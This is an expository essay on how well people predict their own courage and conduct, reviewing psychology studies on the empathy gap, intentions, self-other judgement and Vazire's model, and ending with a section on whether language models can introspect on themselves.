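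All such studies also depend on somebody's judgement of who was brave. Rachman mostly used superior officers' end-of-tour reports. Two other officers graded 52 of these reports without knowing whom they described. They gave the same grade in only 65% of cases, although they never differed by more than one grade. Officers can see whether a man dealt with a bomb, but not always how frightened he was, so a good report may go to a courageous man or a fearless one.

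The men who complete a tour are a selected group, because others have failed a course, transferred or died. In the 1990 study, an explosion killed one of the 28 operators. The operators were formally volunteers, but a suitable man who showed he was unwilling could expect his colleagues' disapproval and perhaps a transfer to a lower-paid branch. His decision to serve was therefore not clear evidence of courage.

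Neither Rachman's studies nor the Fighter study compares soldiers' predictions of what they would do under fire with what they then did. The parachutists predicted how well they would jump, and the operators rated their skill and willingness, but no soldier in these studies predicted a specific act, such as going back for a wounded man, and later had the chance to do it. The 73-point level error from Amsterdam is not a sound estimate for soldiers, because those students had to defy the person in charge to act well. A soldier usually has to do what his training, orders and comrades require of him, so he may prove braver than he expected without being any better at predicting himself.

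## Why do people mispredict themselves?

Vanity could explain why the Amsterdam students expected to report an unethical study and then helped recruit their friends for it. It doesn't explain why other students cheated less than forecasters predicted, or why Rachman's parachutists expected more fear than they later reported. Psychologists have proposed several other causes, which they test by changing one thing, such as how frightened people are when they make a prediction, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

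The cause of a misprediction also affects the kind of error. If everyone is equally overconfident, their predictions are too high, but the ranking of those predictions doesn't change. The ranking becomes less accurate if some people are more overconfident than others, or if people overlook something that affects only some of them.

### Predicting fear while calm

Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, attribute people's mispredictions to the empathy gap, which is the failure, when calm, to foresee how strongly an emotion will affect one's choices. They retell the story of a waitress who began to choke at a retirement party and was so embarrassed that she ran into the women's restroom, where luckily she found someone else. They chose the story because most people can't imagine doing the same. Earlier studies had found such gaps for bodily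 states. For example, people who had just exercised thought thirst would bother them more if they were lost without food or water than people who were about to exercise did.

Embarrassment is a harder test for the theory. Everyone has often been embarrassed, so people should have learned how it affects them. Imagining an awkward scene can also make them feel some embarrassment.

In the first experiment, researchers offered 61 students $2 each to go to the front of their class in five days and try to make it laugh with a funny story. All the students watched an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining*, but 30 decided whether to accept before the clip and 31 decided after it. Five days later, the researchers asked everyone again, this time to tell a story right then.

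| | Agreed five days ahead | Agreed when the time came |
|---|---|---|
| Decided before the clip | 10 of 30 (33%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Decided after the clip | 2 of 31 (6%) | 0 of 31 |

The students who decided while calm had a level error of 20 percentage points, and all six who changed their minds backed out. Those who had just seen the horror film clip were much less willing to commit to telling jokes, although the clip was unrelated to the task.

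Van Boven and his colleagues acknowledge a floor effect: because so few frightened students agreed in advance, they had little room to overestimate themselves. The clip may also have made the predictions more accurate without giving anyone more insight. If fear makes people say no more often, it will improve their predictions when calm people say yes too often and make them worse when calm people predict accurately.

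The second experiment compared real and imagined choices. The experimenters offered 61 students $2 to dance alone in front of their class for three minutes to James Brown's "Sex Machine", and two accepted (3%). Of 52 students who only imagined the offer, 17 said they would accept (33%). Another 90 students imagined it after watching either the *Shining* clip or a clip from *Cry Freedom* chosen to make them angry, and 11 of them (12%) said they would dance. The students also named a price for dancing, which averaged about $33 for the real offer, $9 for the imagined one, and $17 for the one imagined after either film.

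Students who watched the anger clip were less willing to dance than the calm students, and did not differ significantly from the frightened ones. This helps rule out the explanation that the horror film only made students cautious. Anger tends to make people more willing to take risks, so if that explanation were true, the angry students should have been more willing to dance than the calm ones.

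A follow-up with 82 students tested whether the horror clip made people less willing to do any task, or only embarrassing ones. The clip lowered the share willing to dance for $5 from 28% to 12%, a difference that was only marginally significant. It hardly affected their willingness to transcribe two interviews for the same money (50% without the clip, 45% after it). The effect therefore seems specific to embarrassing tasks, though the evidence is thin.

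For the third experiment, the researchers wanted people who would be less anxious than usual. Earlier research had found that aerobic exercise reduces anxiety and raises confidence, so they recruited 48 people on their way into a university gym. They asked half of them before exercising, and half afterwards, whether they would dance to "Shake Your Booty" in front of 20 to 30 students for $5. Twelve of the 24 who had not yet exercised said yes, compared with 19 of the 24 who had. But nobody had to dance, so the experiment can't show that the bolder predictions were less accurate. People who have just exercised may also be more in the mood to dance.

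The researchers didn't measure participants' feelings in any of the experiments because they feared that asking about emotions would weaken the effects they were studying. They relied instead on earlier tests of the films and of exercise. They also leave open whether a film changes what people expect to feel later or only makes them more reluctant when they answer. Even so, unlike overconfidence about one's dancing, the empathy gap explains why an unrelated film would change people's answers.

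People sometimes underestimate their willingness to embarrass themselves. In a 1980 experiment by S. J. Sherman, people were more willing to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone than they had predicted. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that singing to a stranger by phone is less embarrassing than performing for classmates, and that people respond differently to a request for a favour than to an offer of $2. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the result was known.

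The parachutists' overestimate of their fear need not be a counterexample either, because a person can overestimate a feeling and still underestimate what she will do to escape it. Someone about to dance in public can feel better by telling herself that it's only a silly experiment, or by refusing to do it, and in these studies refusing was easy. A trainee parachutist would have had to refuse in front of his instructors and comrades. Embarrassment, which made students refuse to dance, may well have helped to make soldiers jump. The empathy gap can therefore make people too confident or, like the students who cheated less than expected, not confident enough, depending on what the emotion leads them to do.

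The empathy gap could also reduce ordering accuracy if people differ in how strongly fear affects them and don't know it. The first experiment showed no sign of this. Among the students who decided while calm, ten said they would tell a story and twenty said they would not. Four later told one, all of whom had said yes. By the formula for yes-or-no predictions, this gives a correlation of 0.55, the highest possible when ten people say yes and four act. With only four storytellers, the true figure could be much lower. Some of them may also have told a story because they felt obliged to after saying yes.

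### Treating an intention as a forecast

When someone asks whether you will give blood next month, how much you want to is the easiest thing to consider. Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that people predict their own behavior by starting from the strength of their present intention and adjusting too little for everything else that affects whether they will act.

In one experiment, researchers asked participants to take part in a future online survey for a student's research project. They told some participants that their help was crucial to the project and others that it was merely useful. Those who thought their help was crucial reported stronger intentions and predicted that they were more likely to take part, but this made relatively little difference to how many did. A reminder just before the survey had little effect on the predictions but a substantial effect on participation.

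Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, looked for the same mistake in everyday plans. They asked shoppers leaving a hardware store how likely they were to finish their home or garden project within 30 days. The 130 shoppers they later reached had given an average probability of 92%, but 75% said they had finished. Of the 87 who had said they were 100% certain, 13 had not finished.

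The shoppers had already bought their supplies. In a second study, by telephone, adults named a household project or leisure activity that they had not started but hoped to complete within three months. The 266 who answered the follow-up call had predicted a 67% chance of success on average, but only 31% reported success. Those aged 40 or over were no more realistic than younger people.

To test whether thinking about obstacles would help, Poon and colleagues had some participants in both studies rate possible obstacles and competing demands on their time before making their predictions, but this made no significant difference. Participants had not played down the obstacles, since their ratings three months later were no higher than before.

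The researchers then asked students a more specific question, whether they would give blood. Some students first considered a list of things that might prevent them, such as forgetting the date, and things that might help. These students agreed more strongly than the others that such obstacles could stop them, but their predictions were just as high. Nobody checked how many of them gave blood, so this study shows only that the list didn't change their predictions.

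Poon and colleagues conclude that people already allow for the obstacles they can name, but mistakenly trust their intentions as much as ever, even though many obstacles they can't name may also stop them. A nurse who has listed everything she can think of that might stop her reporting a surgeon may therefore still be as confident as before. Other studies, however, have found that drawing attention to obstacles can reduce optimism.

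People with stronger intentions are more likely to succeed, but they also overestimate their chances by more. In the telephone study, each extra point on the ten-point intention scale was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in predicted success but only about 4 in actual success, calculated from the published correlations. If the same holds for courage, a commander should have more faith in a recruit who is firmly resolved to stand his ground than in a lukewarm one, but should also discount the firm recruit's estimate of himself by more. This extrapolates from weekend trips and garden projects, which seldom require overcoming fear.

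Exaggerating the importance of intentions doesn't by itself spoil ordering accuracy. If one person says 90% and another says 50% when their real chances are 50% and 30%, their predictions still put them in the right order. In the hardware-store and telephone studies, predictions correlated with outcomes at 0.36 and 0.29. Statistical models that also included the obstacle ratings did not predict the outcomes significantly better.

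People's predictions rank them less accurately when they differ in something that their intentions don't reflect. If half the participants in a survey receive reminders, the reminded half will take part more often, but people's own predictions will hardly reflect the difference. Intentions can also change between the prediction and the test, and people who are equally determined now may not know whose determination will last. The National Cancer Institute reports that intentions leave 70% to 80% of the variation in health behaviour unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.55. In the research it cites, intentions that stayed fairly stable over a year better predicted whether people attended health screening and kept to a low-fat diet.

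People who trust their intentions too much may also turn down help. The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, by one of the researchers involved, describes a programme for students trying to save money while working away from campus. Those who had to report their progress every two weeks were more successful than those who did not, though both groups had started with the same over-optimistic predictions. Wudarzewski's University of Waterloo thesis, *Great Expectations*, similarly found that people typically benefited from a reminder but undervalued it when deciding whether to pay for one.

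The students were more realistic about each other. According to *Students need help to save money, but don't always know it* (2010), those who undervalued the progress reports for themselves thought the reports would help other students. So they understood why the programme worked but didn't think it applied to them.

### Making an exception of oneself

Emily Balcetis and David Dunning tested whether people make this kind of exception for themselves when predicting whether they would help someone. They asked students to imagine a research assistant accidentally spilling a box of jigsaw pieces, and to estimate how likely they would be to help pick the pieces up and what percentage of other students would help. The scene had two versions, one with the student alone and one with the student sitting in a group. The researchers then staged the accident. Dunning (2013) reports the results in *The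 paradox of knowing*.

| | Alone | In a group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that oneself would help | about 90% | about 90% | none |
| Predicted share of other students who would help | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Actual share who helped | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

People are less likely to help when others are present. Each person hesitates, sees the others hesitating, and takes that as a reason to do nothing. The students evidently had some grasp of this, because they predicted most of the drop in other people's helping, but they expected no drop in their own.

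In the group version, the students overpredicted their own helping by 67 points. Of this error, 18 points came from thinking they would be more helpful than other students when alone. Another 22 points came from ignoring the effect of the group, which they estimated would lower other people's helping by that amount. The remaining 27 points came from overestimating how many people in general would help in a group. If they had applied their beliefs about others to themselves, their error would have been less than half as large, but they would still have expected twice as much help as people gave.

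*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two further experiments with similar results. In one, students gave 23% less money to charity after a boring video put them in a bad mood. In the other, students who were anonymous cheated more on a quiz they marked themselves. Forecasters expected both effects in other people, though they underestimated them. They thought their own generosity and honesty would stay the same.

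Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". He argues that people see others as subject to pressures, such as a crowd's opinion or the smell of fresh cookies, but see their own conduct as the product of their character, plans and free will. If he is right, this error may be closely related to people's tendency to give their own intentions too much weight. A person knows directly that she intends to help, but to predict what a stranger will do, she has to rely on what people usually do.

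Whether this mistake spoils the ordering depends on whether everyone faces the same situation. All of Milgram's men faced the same experimenter, so a shared failure to allow for him would mostly cause level error. But suppose 100 students are alone when the box falls and another 100 are in groups, and they help at the rates in the table. Someone who knows only which students are alone can predict who will help with a correlation of

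$$\frac{50 \times 77 - 50 \times 23}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 73 \times 127}} \approx 0.28$$

That is close to the average that Zell and Krizan found for self-rated ability. The students' predictions would not reflect this information at all, because the students gave the same answer whether or not they were in a group. The same could happen with soldiers or whistleblowers. Two nurses may be equally sure that they would report a surgeon, even though only one works on a ward where colleagues back each other up.

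To rank people correctly by how they will behave in the same situation, you need to know how they differ. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that people predicted their own behaviour better when they considered how often they had done the thing before and what they were generally like. People don't always use this information when they have it. Students predicting their exam marks, for example, give too much weight to the mark they are aiming for. Someone who has never been in danger has no past behaviour in danger to draw on.

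### Thinking well of oneself

People may also expect to act well because they like to think of themselves as good. One way to test this is to compare cultures that differ in how much they value standing out as an individual. Individualist cultures emphasise independence and personal choice, while collectivist cultures emphasise social roles and group harmony.

*Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports four studies. In the first three, people from individualist cultures overestimated how likely they were to share out a reward generously, give money or avoid being rude. People from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate about themselves. Both groups were roughly right about their peers. In the fourth study, collectivists and individualists came from the same cultural group, and the collectivists were again more accurate.

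Dunning describes one of the comparisons, from a summer school on Mallorca. Children predicted how many sweets they would give to other children if asked, and a week later someone asked them. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, on average gave as many as they had predicted.

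These results suggest that people don't inevitably overestimate their own goodness. But they don't show that people who do so are trying to flatter themselves. Dunning's explanation for the difference is that people in individualist cultures learn to see their actions as products of their own will, so they overlook the pressures on them. That would make the overestimation another case of misguided exceptionalism. A norm of modesty could also lower people's predictions without improving their self-knowledge, as a frightening film might. The Spanish children's predictions were also accurate only on average, so individual children could still have been wrong about themselves.

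Culture may not be the right explanation either. National Affairs' *People of the world*, a digest of social science research, summarises a study by Steve Loughnan and colleagues of how far people in 15 countries saw themselves as better than average. This bias was greater in countries with more unequal incomes, and inequality predicted it better than individualism did. The study compared self-ratings across countries and didn't check predictions against conduct. Fifteen countries are also too few to separate the effect of inequality from the effects of other differences between them. But an unequal society may give people stronger reasons to see themselves as superior, which would fit an explanation based on self-flattery.

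Some other evidence suggests that people can be optimistic about themselves without self-flattery. In the telephone study, people were as confident about completing leisure activities as household projects, though leisure activities earn little moral credit. Poon and colleagues could explain their results without assuming wishful thinking. Self-flattery also does not explain why a horror film made students less willing to promise to tell a funny story. It more plausibly explains the part of the error that appears only when people compare themselves with others, such as the 18 points by which the students thought themselves more helpful than others when alone.

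If some people flatter themselves more than others, their self-ratings won't rank them correctly. An applicant who admits she might not report a colleague's fraud will look less honest than one who is just as likely to stay silent but has never doubted that he would report it.

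## Do other people predict us better than we predict ourselves?

An employer who doubts an applicant's claim that he would report a colleague's fraud can ask other people. A stranger may know how often employees report fraud, a former manager may have a record of how the applicant behaved in an earlier job, and his wife or an old friend knows him personally. None of them can see his thoughts, but most have less reason than he does to think well of him.

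### A stranger who knows how people behave

People usually say they would behave better than their peers. Either they overrate themselves or they underrate their peers, and Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tried to find out which. They asked people to predict their own conduct and that of their peers, then compared both predictions with what people did. The table shows two of these studies and a similar one on voting in a US presidential election, with figures from Dunning.

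| | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | Actual conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate.

People predicted others much more accurately than themselves. In the three studies, their predictions were too high by 13, 3 and 6 percentage points for others, and by 40, 23 and 29 points for themselves. Giving the same answer for themselves as for others would have reduced the overestimate by at least two thirds in every study.

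The last two studies in *Feeling "holier than thou"* suggest why they didn't. People readily used figures on how a population behaves to predict what others would do, but were unwilling to use them to predict their own behavior. Mazzocco and Reitler later found something similar with Milgram's results.

A person might still be better than a stranger at ordering accuracy. Someone who says she will vote could be much more likely to vote than someone who says she won't, even if both exaggerate. But in one of the voting studies that Dunning describes, students' predictions about themselves correlated with their voting at 0.51, and other students' predictions about them correlated at 0.48. (Those predictions were presumably more finely graded than yes or no, or concerned a different election. If 90% say yes and 61% vote, yes-or-no answers can't correlate with voting above about 0.42.)

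The other students had only five brief pieces of information about the person they were predicting. In the voting study in the table, this included how interested she was in the election and how pleased she would be if her candidate won. The result suggests that the useful part of what she knew about herself fitted into a few lines, and that a stranger could use it about as well as she could. It doesn't show that inside knowledge is useless, because she had supplied the information herself.

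An employer could try the same approach by asking the applicant how he feels about his colleagues or about losing his job, then predicting what he would do without asking him to predict it himself. This may work less well for fraud than for voting. Researchers know that interested people vote more, and people can report how interested they are. It is less clear which of an applicant's present feelings would matter if he found that a friend was stealing.

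### Someone with the person's record

A student predicting her exam mark can consider her past marks and the mark she is aiming for. Dunning and Erik Helzer found that people thought past performance was the better guide when they were predicting somebody else, but thought that somebody predicting them would do better to know what they were aiming for.

In one study of an exam and another of a laboratory task, people predicting their own performance relied more on their aims than peers paired with them did, and the peers relied more on the person's past achievement. This explained why the peers were less optimistic and therefore more accurate. The peers didn't need any extra information, since the students knew their own past marks but gave them too little weight.

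How much a record of past conduct can improve a prediction depends on its length and on how consistently people behave. If any two acts by the same people correlate at *r*, the average of *k* earlier acts correlates with the next act at

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

Hartshorne and May found a correlation of 0.2 between children's honesty in different situations. At that level, one earlier act would predict the next at 0.2, four together would predict it at about 0.32, and ten at about 0.38. Someone who knew each person's general tendency exactly would reach only 0.45. A manager who had seen an employee face ten varied temptations could therefore predict a single act nearly as well as if he knew the employee's general honesty exactly. If he had seen only one, he would know rather little about that honesty, however memorable the occasion was.

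Other people have no record of how an untested person acts in the relevant situation. A job applicant who has never discovered a fraud knows that he wants to be someone who would report it, but his former manager has never seen him face that choice. She may have related evidence, such as a time when he admitted an expensive mistake. If she doesn't, her best prediction is the base rate, meaning how often people in general report fraud, and a stranger could predict his behavior just as well.

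### People who know someone well

Most people expect a person to know herself better than her friends and relatives do, even though they have usually watched her for years. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people judge themselves and others they know well on 25 everyday behaviours, such as watching television, arguing and being alone. The residents thought people judged themselves more accurately on every behaviour except laughing.

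To test this, the researchers asked 80 students to rate how much they did each behaviour compared with the average person. Up to three people who knew each student well, mostly friends and parents, made the same ratings online. The students then spent four days wearing a small recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes, but they couldn't tell when it was recording. Research assistants listened to about 300 recordings for each student and noted what the student was doing. The recordings captured 20 of the behaviours well enough to analyse.

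Across these behaviours, the students' own ratings correlated with their recorded behaviour at 0.26 on average, as did the combined ratings of people who knew them. The average for a single friend's ratings was 0.23. The correlations differed widely between behaviours, and some of those differences appear here.

| | Student's own rating | Others' combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
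| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The second row is weak evidence that people know best how they handle conflict, because the assistants heard arguing in only 0.2% of recordings, less than one recording per student. The differences for arguing, talking one-on-one and attending class were statistically significant, but with 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance. The evidence that friends and students were about equally accurate overall is stronger than the evidence about who was better at judging particular behaviors.

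Friends and students also knew partly different things. When Vazire and Mehl combined both ratings, the average correlation with behaviour rose to 0.33. Some of that rise comes from fitting a formula to the same people it is tested on, but most of it is what you would expect from two moderately accurate judges who only partly agree.

Many of the informants were parents or friends from home who did not see the student during those four days, yet their impressions carried over to a different setting. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask an applicant's wife how he would behave at work. But watching television and going to class are habits that don't require overcoming fear. The students also had an advantage over the informants, since they could have changed their behaviour to match their own ratings while wearing the recorder.

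Outsiders had a clearer advantage in other studies. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted people's behaviour in a laboratory better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison. One of the traits on which acquaintances did better was assertiveness, which is closer to courage than most of what the recorders picked up. According to Vazire and Mehl, acquaintances' ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with behaviour, compared with 0.28 for self-ratings.

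People predict their own futures better than their acquaintances do in studies where they also report the outcome. In one, people predicted events such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that fell flat, and reported six months later whether the events had happened. Their predictions were more accurate than those of people close to them. But a man who thinks of himself as punctual may both predict that he won't forget an appointment and fail to remember the one he missed. The same problem affects Rachman's finding that trainee parachutists who felt more capable later reported less fear, because each man rated both his own capability and his own fear.

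Life events are a fairer test if nobody involved in the ratings controls them. Vazire and Mehl cite research on military training in which other people's ratings of recruits' personality problems helped predict early discharge, even after accounting for the recruits' own ratings. In another study they cite, a spouse's rating of how well a heart patient could cope predicted whether the patient survived the next four years, again after accounting for the patient's own rating.

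Dunning also reports that roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last better than the student did, and that in the US Navy, peers' ratings of officers predicted early promotion better than the officers' self-ratings. The Navy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because promotion depends partly on an officer's reputation, which peers' ratings also measure. The earlier study of Marine candidates had a similar weakness if those who judged combat performance had heard what the candidates' comrades thought of them.

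In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) combined research on 44,178 people in 263 samples and found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. Seeing someone often made raters somewhat more accurate, but large gains in accuracy required being close to the person. A close friend who sees an applicant once a month may therefore judge his personality better than a colleague who has sat beside him for ten years.

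### Which traits do outsiders judge best?

Simine Vazire, one of the researchers who used the recorders, argues in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) that whether we or other people know more about one of our traits depends on two features of the trait. These are observability, which is how easily other people can see it, and evaluativeness, which is how much people care about having or lacking it.

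The model predicts that people judge themselves best on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety. Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) adds the example of self-esteem. If a man feels extraordinarily proud of himself, he has high self-esteem whatever his friends think. The model also predicts that other people are better judges of highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because people have a motive to be wrong about themselves on these traits.

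People can also be wrong about themselves without flattering themselves. *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves* (Vazire and Carlson, 2011) attributes some blind spots to a lack of information. A man may not know that he sounds angry on the telephone, because he is focused on the call rather than his voice.

Psychologists often show these possibilities in the Johari window, a four-box diagram named after its inventors, Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham. A trait is in the "open area" if both the person and others can judge it, in the "hidden area" if only the person can, in the "blind spot" if only others can, and in the "unknown area" if nobody can.

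Vazire tested her model by comparing people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and strangers. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) reports that extraversion fell in the open area, anxiety and similar traits in the hidden area, and intelligence in the blind spot. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's opinions of themselves on flattering traits hardly matched reality, and that those close to them were also generous but more realistic.

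Later tests have only partly supported the model. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, Beer and Vazire (2017) recorded 87 people over two days, collected ratings from the participants, people who knew them and strangers, and found modest effects.

Neubauer and colleagues tested six abilities in 448 Austrian school pupils and compared the results with each pupil's self-rating and the ratings of two randomly chosen classmates. Pupils and classmates could both judge creativity to some extent. The 18-year-olds had some insight into their own spatial ability, but their classmates had none, and among the 14-year-olds neither pupils nor classmates could judge it. The researchers had expected classmates to judge both abilities better than the pupils themselves. In the younger group, classmates could judge verbal intelligence but pupils could not judge their own,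 although the researchers had expected both to be able to.

The model was more accurate for emotional skills. Among the 14-year-olds, only the pupils themselves could judge how well they handled their emotions. But the test of this skill described emotional situations and asked pupils to choose the best of four responses. A pupil could do well by knowing what a calm person would do, without being able to stay calm, so she may be no better than her classmates at predicting how she would behave.

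On average, the classmates in this study were not close friends of the pupils they rated. In *Believing in one's abilities*, Neubauer and Hofer (2022) summarise this study and two later ones, and report that romantic partners and friends were often more accurate than acquaintances or strangers. This agrees with Connelly and Ones's findings on personality.

None of these tests measured courage. They suggest that outsiders are somewhat better than we are at judging traits we like to think we have, but the model is too unreliable to predict who would know more about any particular trait.

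### Where does courage fall?

Courage is hard to place in Vazire's model because it involves both private fear and visible conduct. A woman who says "I would be terrified" is describing a feeling that she can observe and others mostly can't, and she is unlikely to be saying it to look good. Under the model, her prediction should be more accurate than an onlooker's, although the empathy gap could still lead her to misjudge how strong the fear would be.

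If she says "I would go in anyway", the model implies that other people could predict her behaviour better than she could, because they could see whether she went in and she would like to believe that she would. The evidence on buying daffodils and voting suggests that they would also be less likely to exaggerate her chances of going in.

Judging whether a woman is brave requires knowing both whether she was afraid and what she did. An onlooker may mistake fearlessness for courage. She knows whether she was afraid, but she may give herself too much credit for small acts of persistence. Someone who knows about her fear and has also watched what she does can judge better than either. For example, a husband who has heard his wife say she dreads every meeting with her manager, and has seen her go and object anyway, has good evidence that she is brave in that kind of situation.

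Replying to readers of her essay, Vazire (National Humanities Center, 2010) similarly suggested that people who are very close to someone are probably the best judges of traits that are both internal and evaluative, such as insecurity. She wrote that strangers and even friends find these traits hard to detect.

Connelly and Ones's results only partly support applying this to courage. Closeness helped raters most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with highly evaluative traits, such as agreeableness. One likely reason is that people hide conduct that would make them look bad, even from those they live with. A man who kept quiet while his manager humiliated a colleague may not tell his wife, so she may know how anxious he is but overestimate how well he behaves.

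A more basic difficulty arises when nobody has seen the person tested. David Funder, a personality psychologist, divides accurate judgement of a person into four steps, which Connelly and Ones use to organise their analysis, and an error at any step can spoil the judgement. The person must be in a situation that lets the trait show, and the judge must be able to see the resulting behaviour, notice it, and interpret it correctly.

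Jones never met danger, so any judgment of his courage fails at the first step. However observant, impartial and devoted his acquaintances were, they had no brave or cowardly act to interpret. Connelly and Ones point out that judging oneself involves the same steps, so Jones had no advantage over them here. His courage in serious danger may have been in the unknown area, where neither he nor anyone else could judge it.

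His acquaintances could still draw on what they had seen of his ordinary life, but they would have been guessing how he would behave in one kind of situation from how he behaved in another. The students' friends in the recorder study were rating things they had often seen, so the 0.26 for those friends is probably too high for predictions of untested courage.

Agreement among several of a man's acquaintances can also be misleading. Friends talk to each other, and all of them may have heard him say that he would never back down. If they believed him, their answers would mostly repeat his own opinion of himself. An employer or commander can reduce this problem by asking each of them what they have seen him do.

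### When outsiders expect too much courage

The students who predicted daffodil sales had probably seen many people walk past a charity stall. In less familiar situations, outsiders can be badly wrong, as most people were when they predicted how others would behave in Milgram's experiment and the Amsterdam study. Outsiders' predictions for embarrassing situations can even be worse than people's predictions for themselves.

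In *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) gave 174 students in a lecture a sheet describing an offer of $5 to mime in front of the class. They might have to imitate a blender, a stapler or a willow tree until somebody guessed it. The offer was real for half the students, and the other half only imagined it. All of them said whether they would accept and estimated how many of the students with the real offer would.

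In a second experiment, another 270 students considered dancing alone on a stage for a minute to Rick James's "Super Freak", also for $5. This time each predicted the choice of one randomly selected student who had the real offer.

| | Mime | Dance |
|---|---|---|
| Students imagining the offer who said they would accept | 31% | 31% |
| What those students predicted for others with the real offer | 43% | 36% |
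| Students with the real offer who accepted | 15% | 8% |

Students estimated, on average, that 43% of others would mime. The 36% is the share of students who expected the person they were predicting to dance, not an estimate of how many people would dance.

The students expected too much boldness from themselves, but even more from others. Their predictions for the mime were too high by 16 percentage points for themselves and 28 for their classmates. This reverses the pattern for charity and voting, where people thought they were better than their peers and predicted their own behavior less accurately than their peers' behavior.

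This is probably because people hide embarrassment. A student feels her own reluctance to perform but sees only composed faces around her, so she concludes that the others mind less than she does. Dunning describes the same mistake among students who have private doubts about drinking to excess, don't realise that others share them, and go along with the crowd.

People seem prone to both mistakes about courage. They overrate themselves because they like to think they are brave, and they overrate others because they can't see each other's fear. The first effect was apparently stronger in the obedience studies, where people in Poland and Amsterdam expected more defiance from themselves than from the average person. The second was stronger for embarrassing performances. These experiments don't show which would be stronger in a fire, where fear is private but few people would be ashamed to admit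 it.

To learn how students predicted others, Van Boven and colleagues also asked everyone in the dancing experiment to name the lowest price they would accept and to guess the lowest price of the student they were predicting. Students who named a higher price for themselves guessed a higher one for the other student. Beyond this, their guesses did not depend on how much they thought the other student would worry about being watched.

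The predictors seem to have asked themselves what they would do, then assumed that the other person would be somewhat bolder. An outsider who predicts this way is subject to the same empathy gap as the person she is predicting, so she makes the same mistake about fear and may add one of her own.

Facing the real offer made students somewhat better at guessing each other's prices. Students who were really offered money to dance wanted about $53 on average. Those who only imagined the offer guessed that a student who really had it would want about $13, while those who had it themselves guessed about $19, still well below half the actual average. The mime produced a similar pattern, but the difference between the two groups' guesses was only marginally significant.

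Asking more outsiders would not have corrected this, because most of them erred in the same direction. The average guess of a hundred calm students would have been more stable than a single guess, but still much too low. An outsider who had watched the offer made to one earlier class could have predicted far better by counting how many students accepted.

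## Do language models have inside knowledge of themselves?

When a user asks a language model whether it would refuse to help cover up a fraud, the model will usually give a fluent first-person answer, which may be right. But a model can describe itself correctly using only information available to outsiders, so a correct answer doesn't show that it has an advantage over them.

### Describing oneself without looking inward

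Developers first train a language model to continue enormous amounts of text, including science fiction, articles about AI and people's descriptions of their own minds. They then usually fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, such as good replies to users. Either stage can teach a model what to say about itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". This is true when GPT-4o produces it, but the model probably got it from fine-tuning or from its instructions.

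A model can also learn more specific facts about itself from training. For example, if its training included many corrections of its arithmetic, it may describe itself as bad at three-digit multiplication. Another model with access to those corrections could reach the same conclusion about the first model.

A third source is what the model has just written. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Comşa and Shanahan were willing to call a correct answer introspection if the setting had helped cause it.

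Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think it is too generous to count a self-report as introspection just because it is correct and caused by the state it describes. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she says she has a fever, her answer is correct and her temperature caused it, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it tells an AI about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

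They repeated the temperature task with four models from OpenAI and Google, sometimes asking for a "factual" sentence and sometimes for a "crazy" one. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. The models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

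Binder and his colleagues designed a test of privileged access that accounts for all these sources. They trained two models to predict the behaviour of one of them, gave both the same kind of evidence, and compared their accuracy. If the model predicting itself did better, it must have drawn on something besides that evidence.

The researchers asked the model how it would respond to a given prompt. For example, they asked what the second character of its answer would be, whether it would give an odd or an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt itself to see how it responded.

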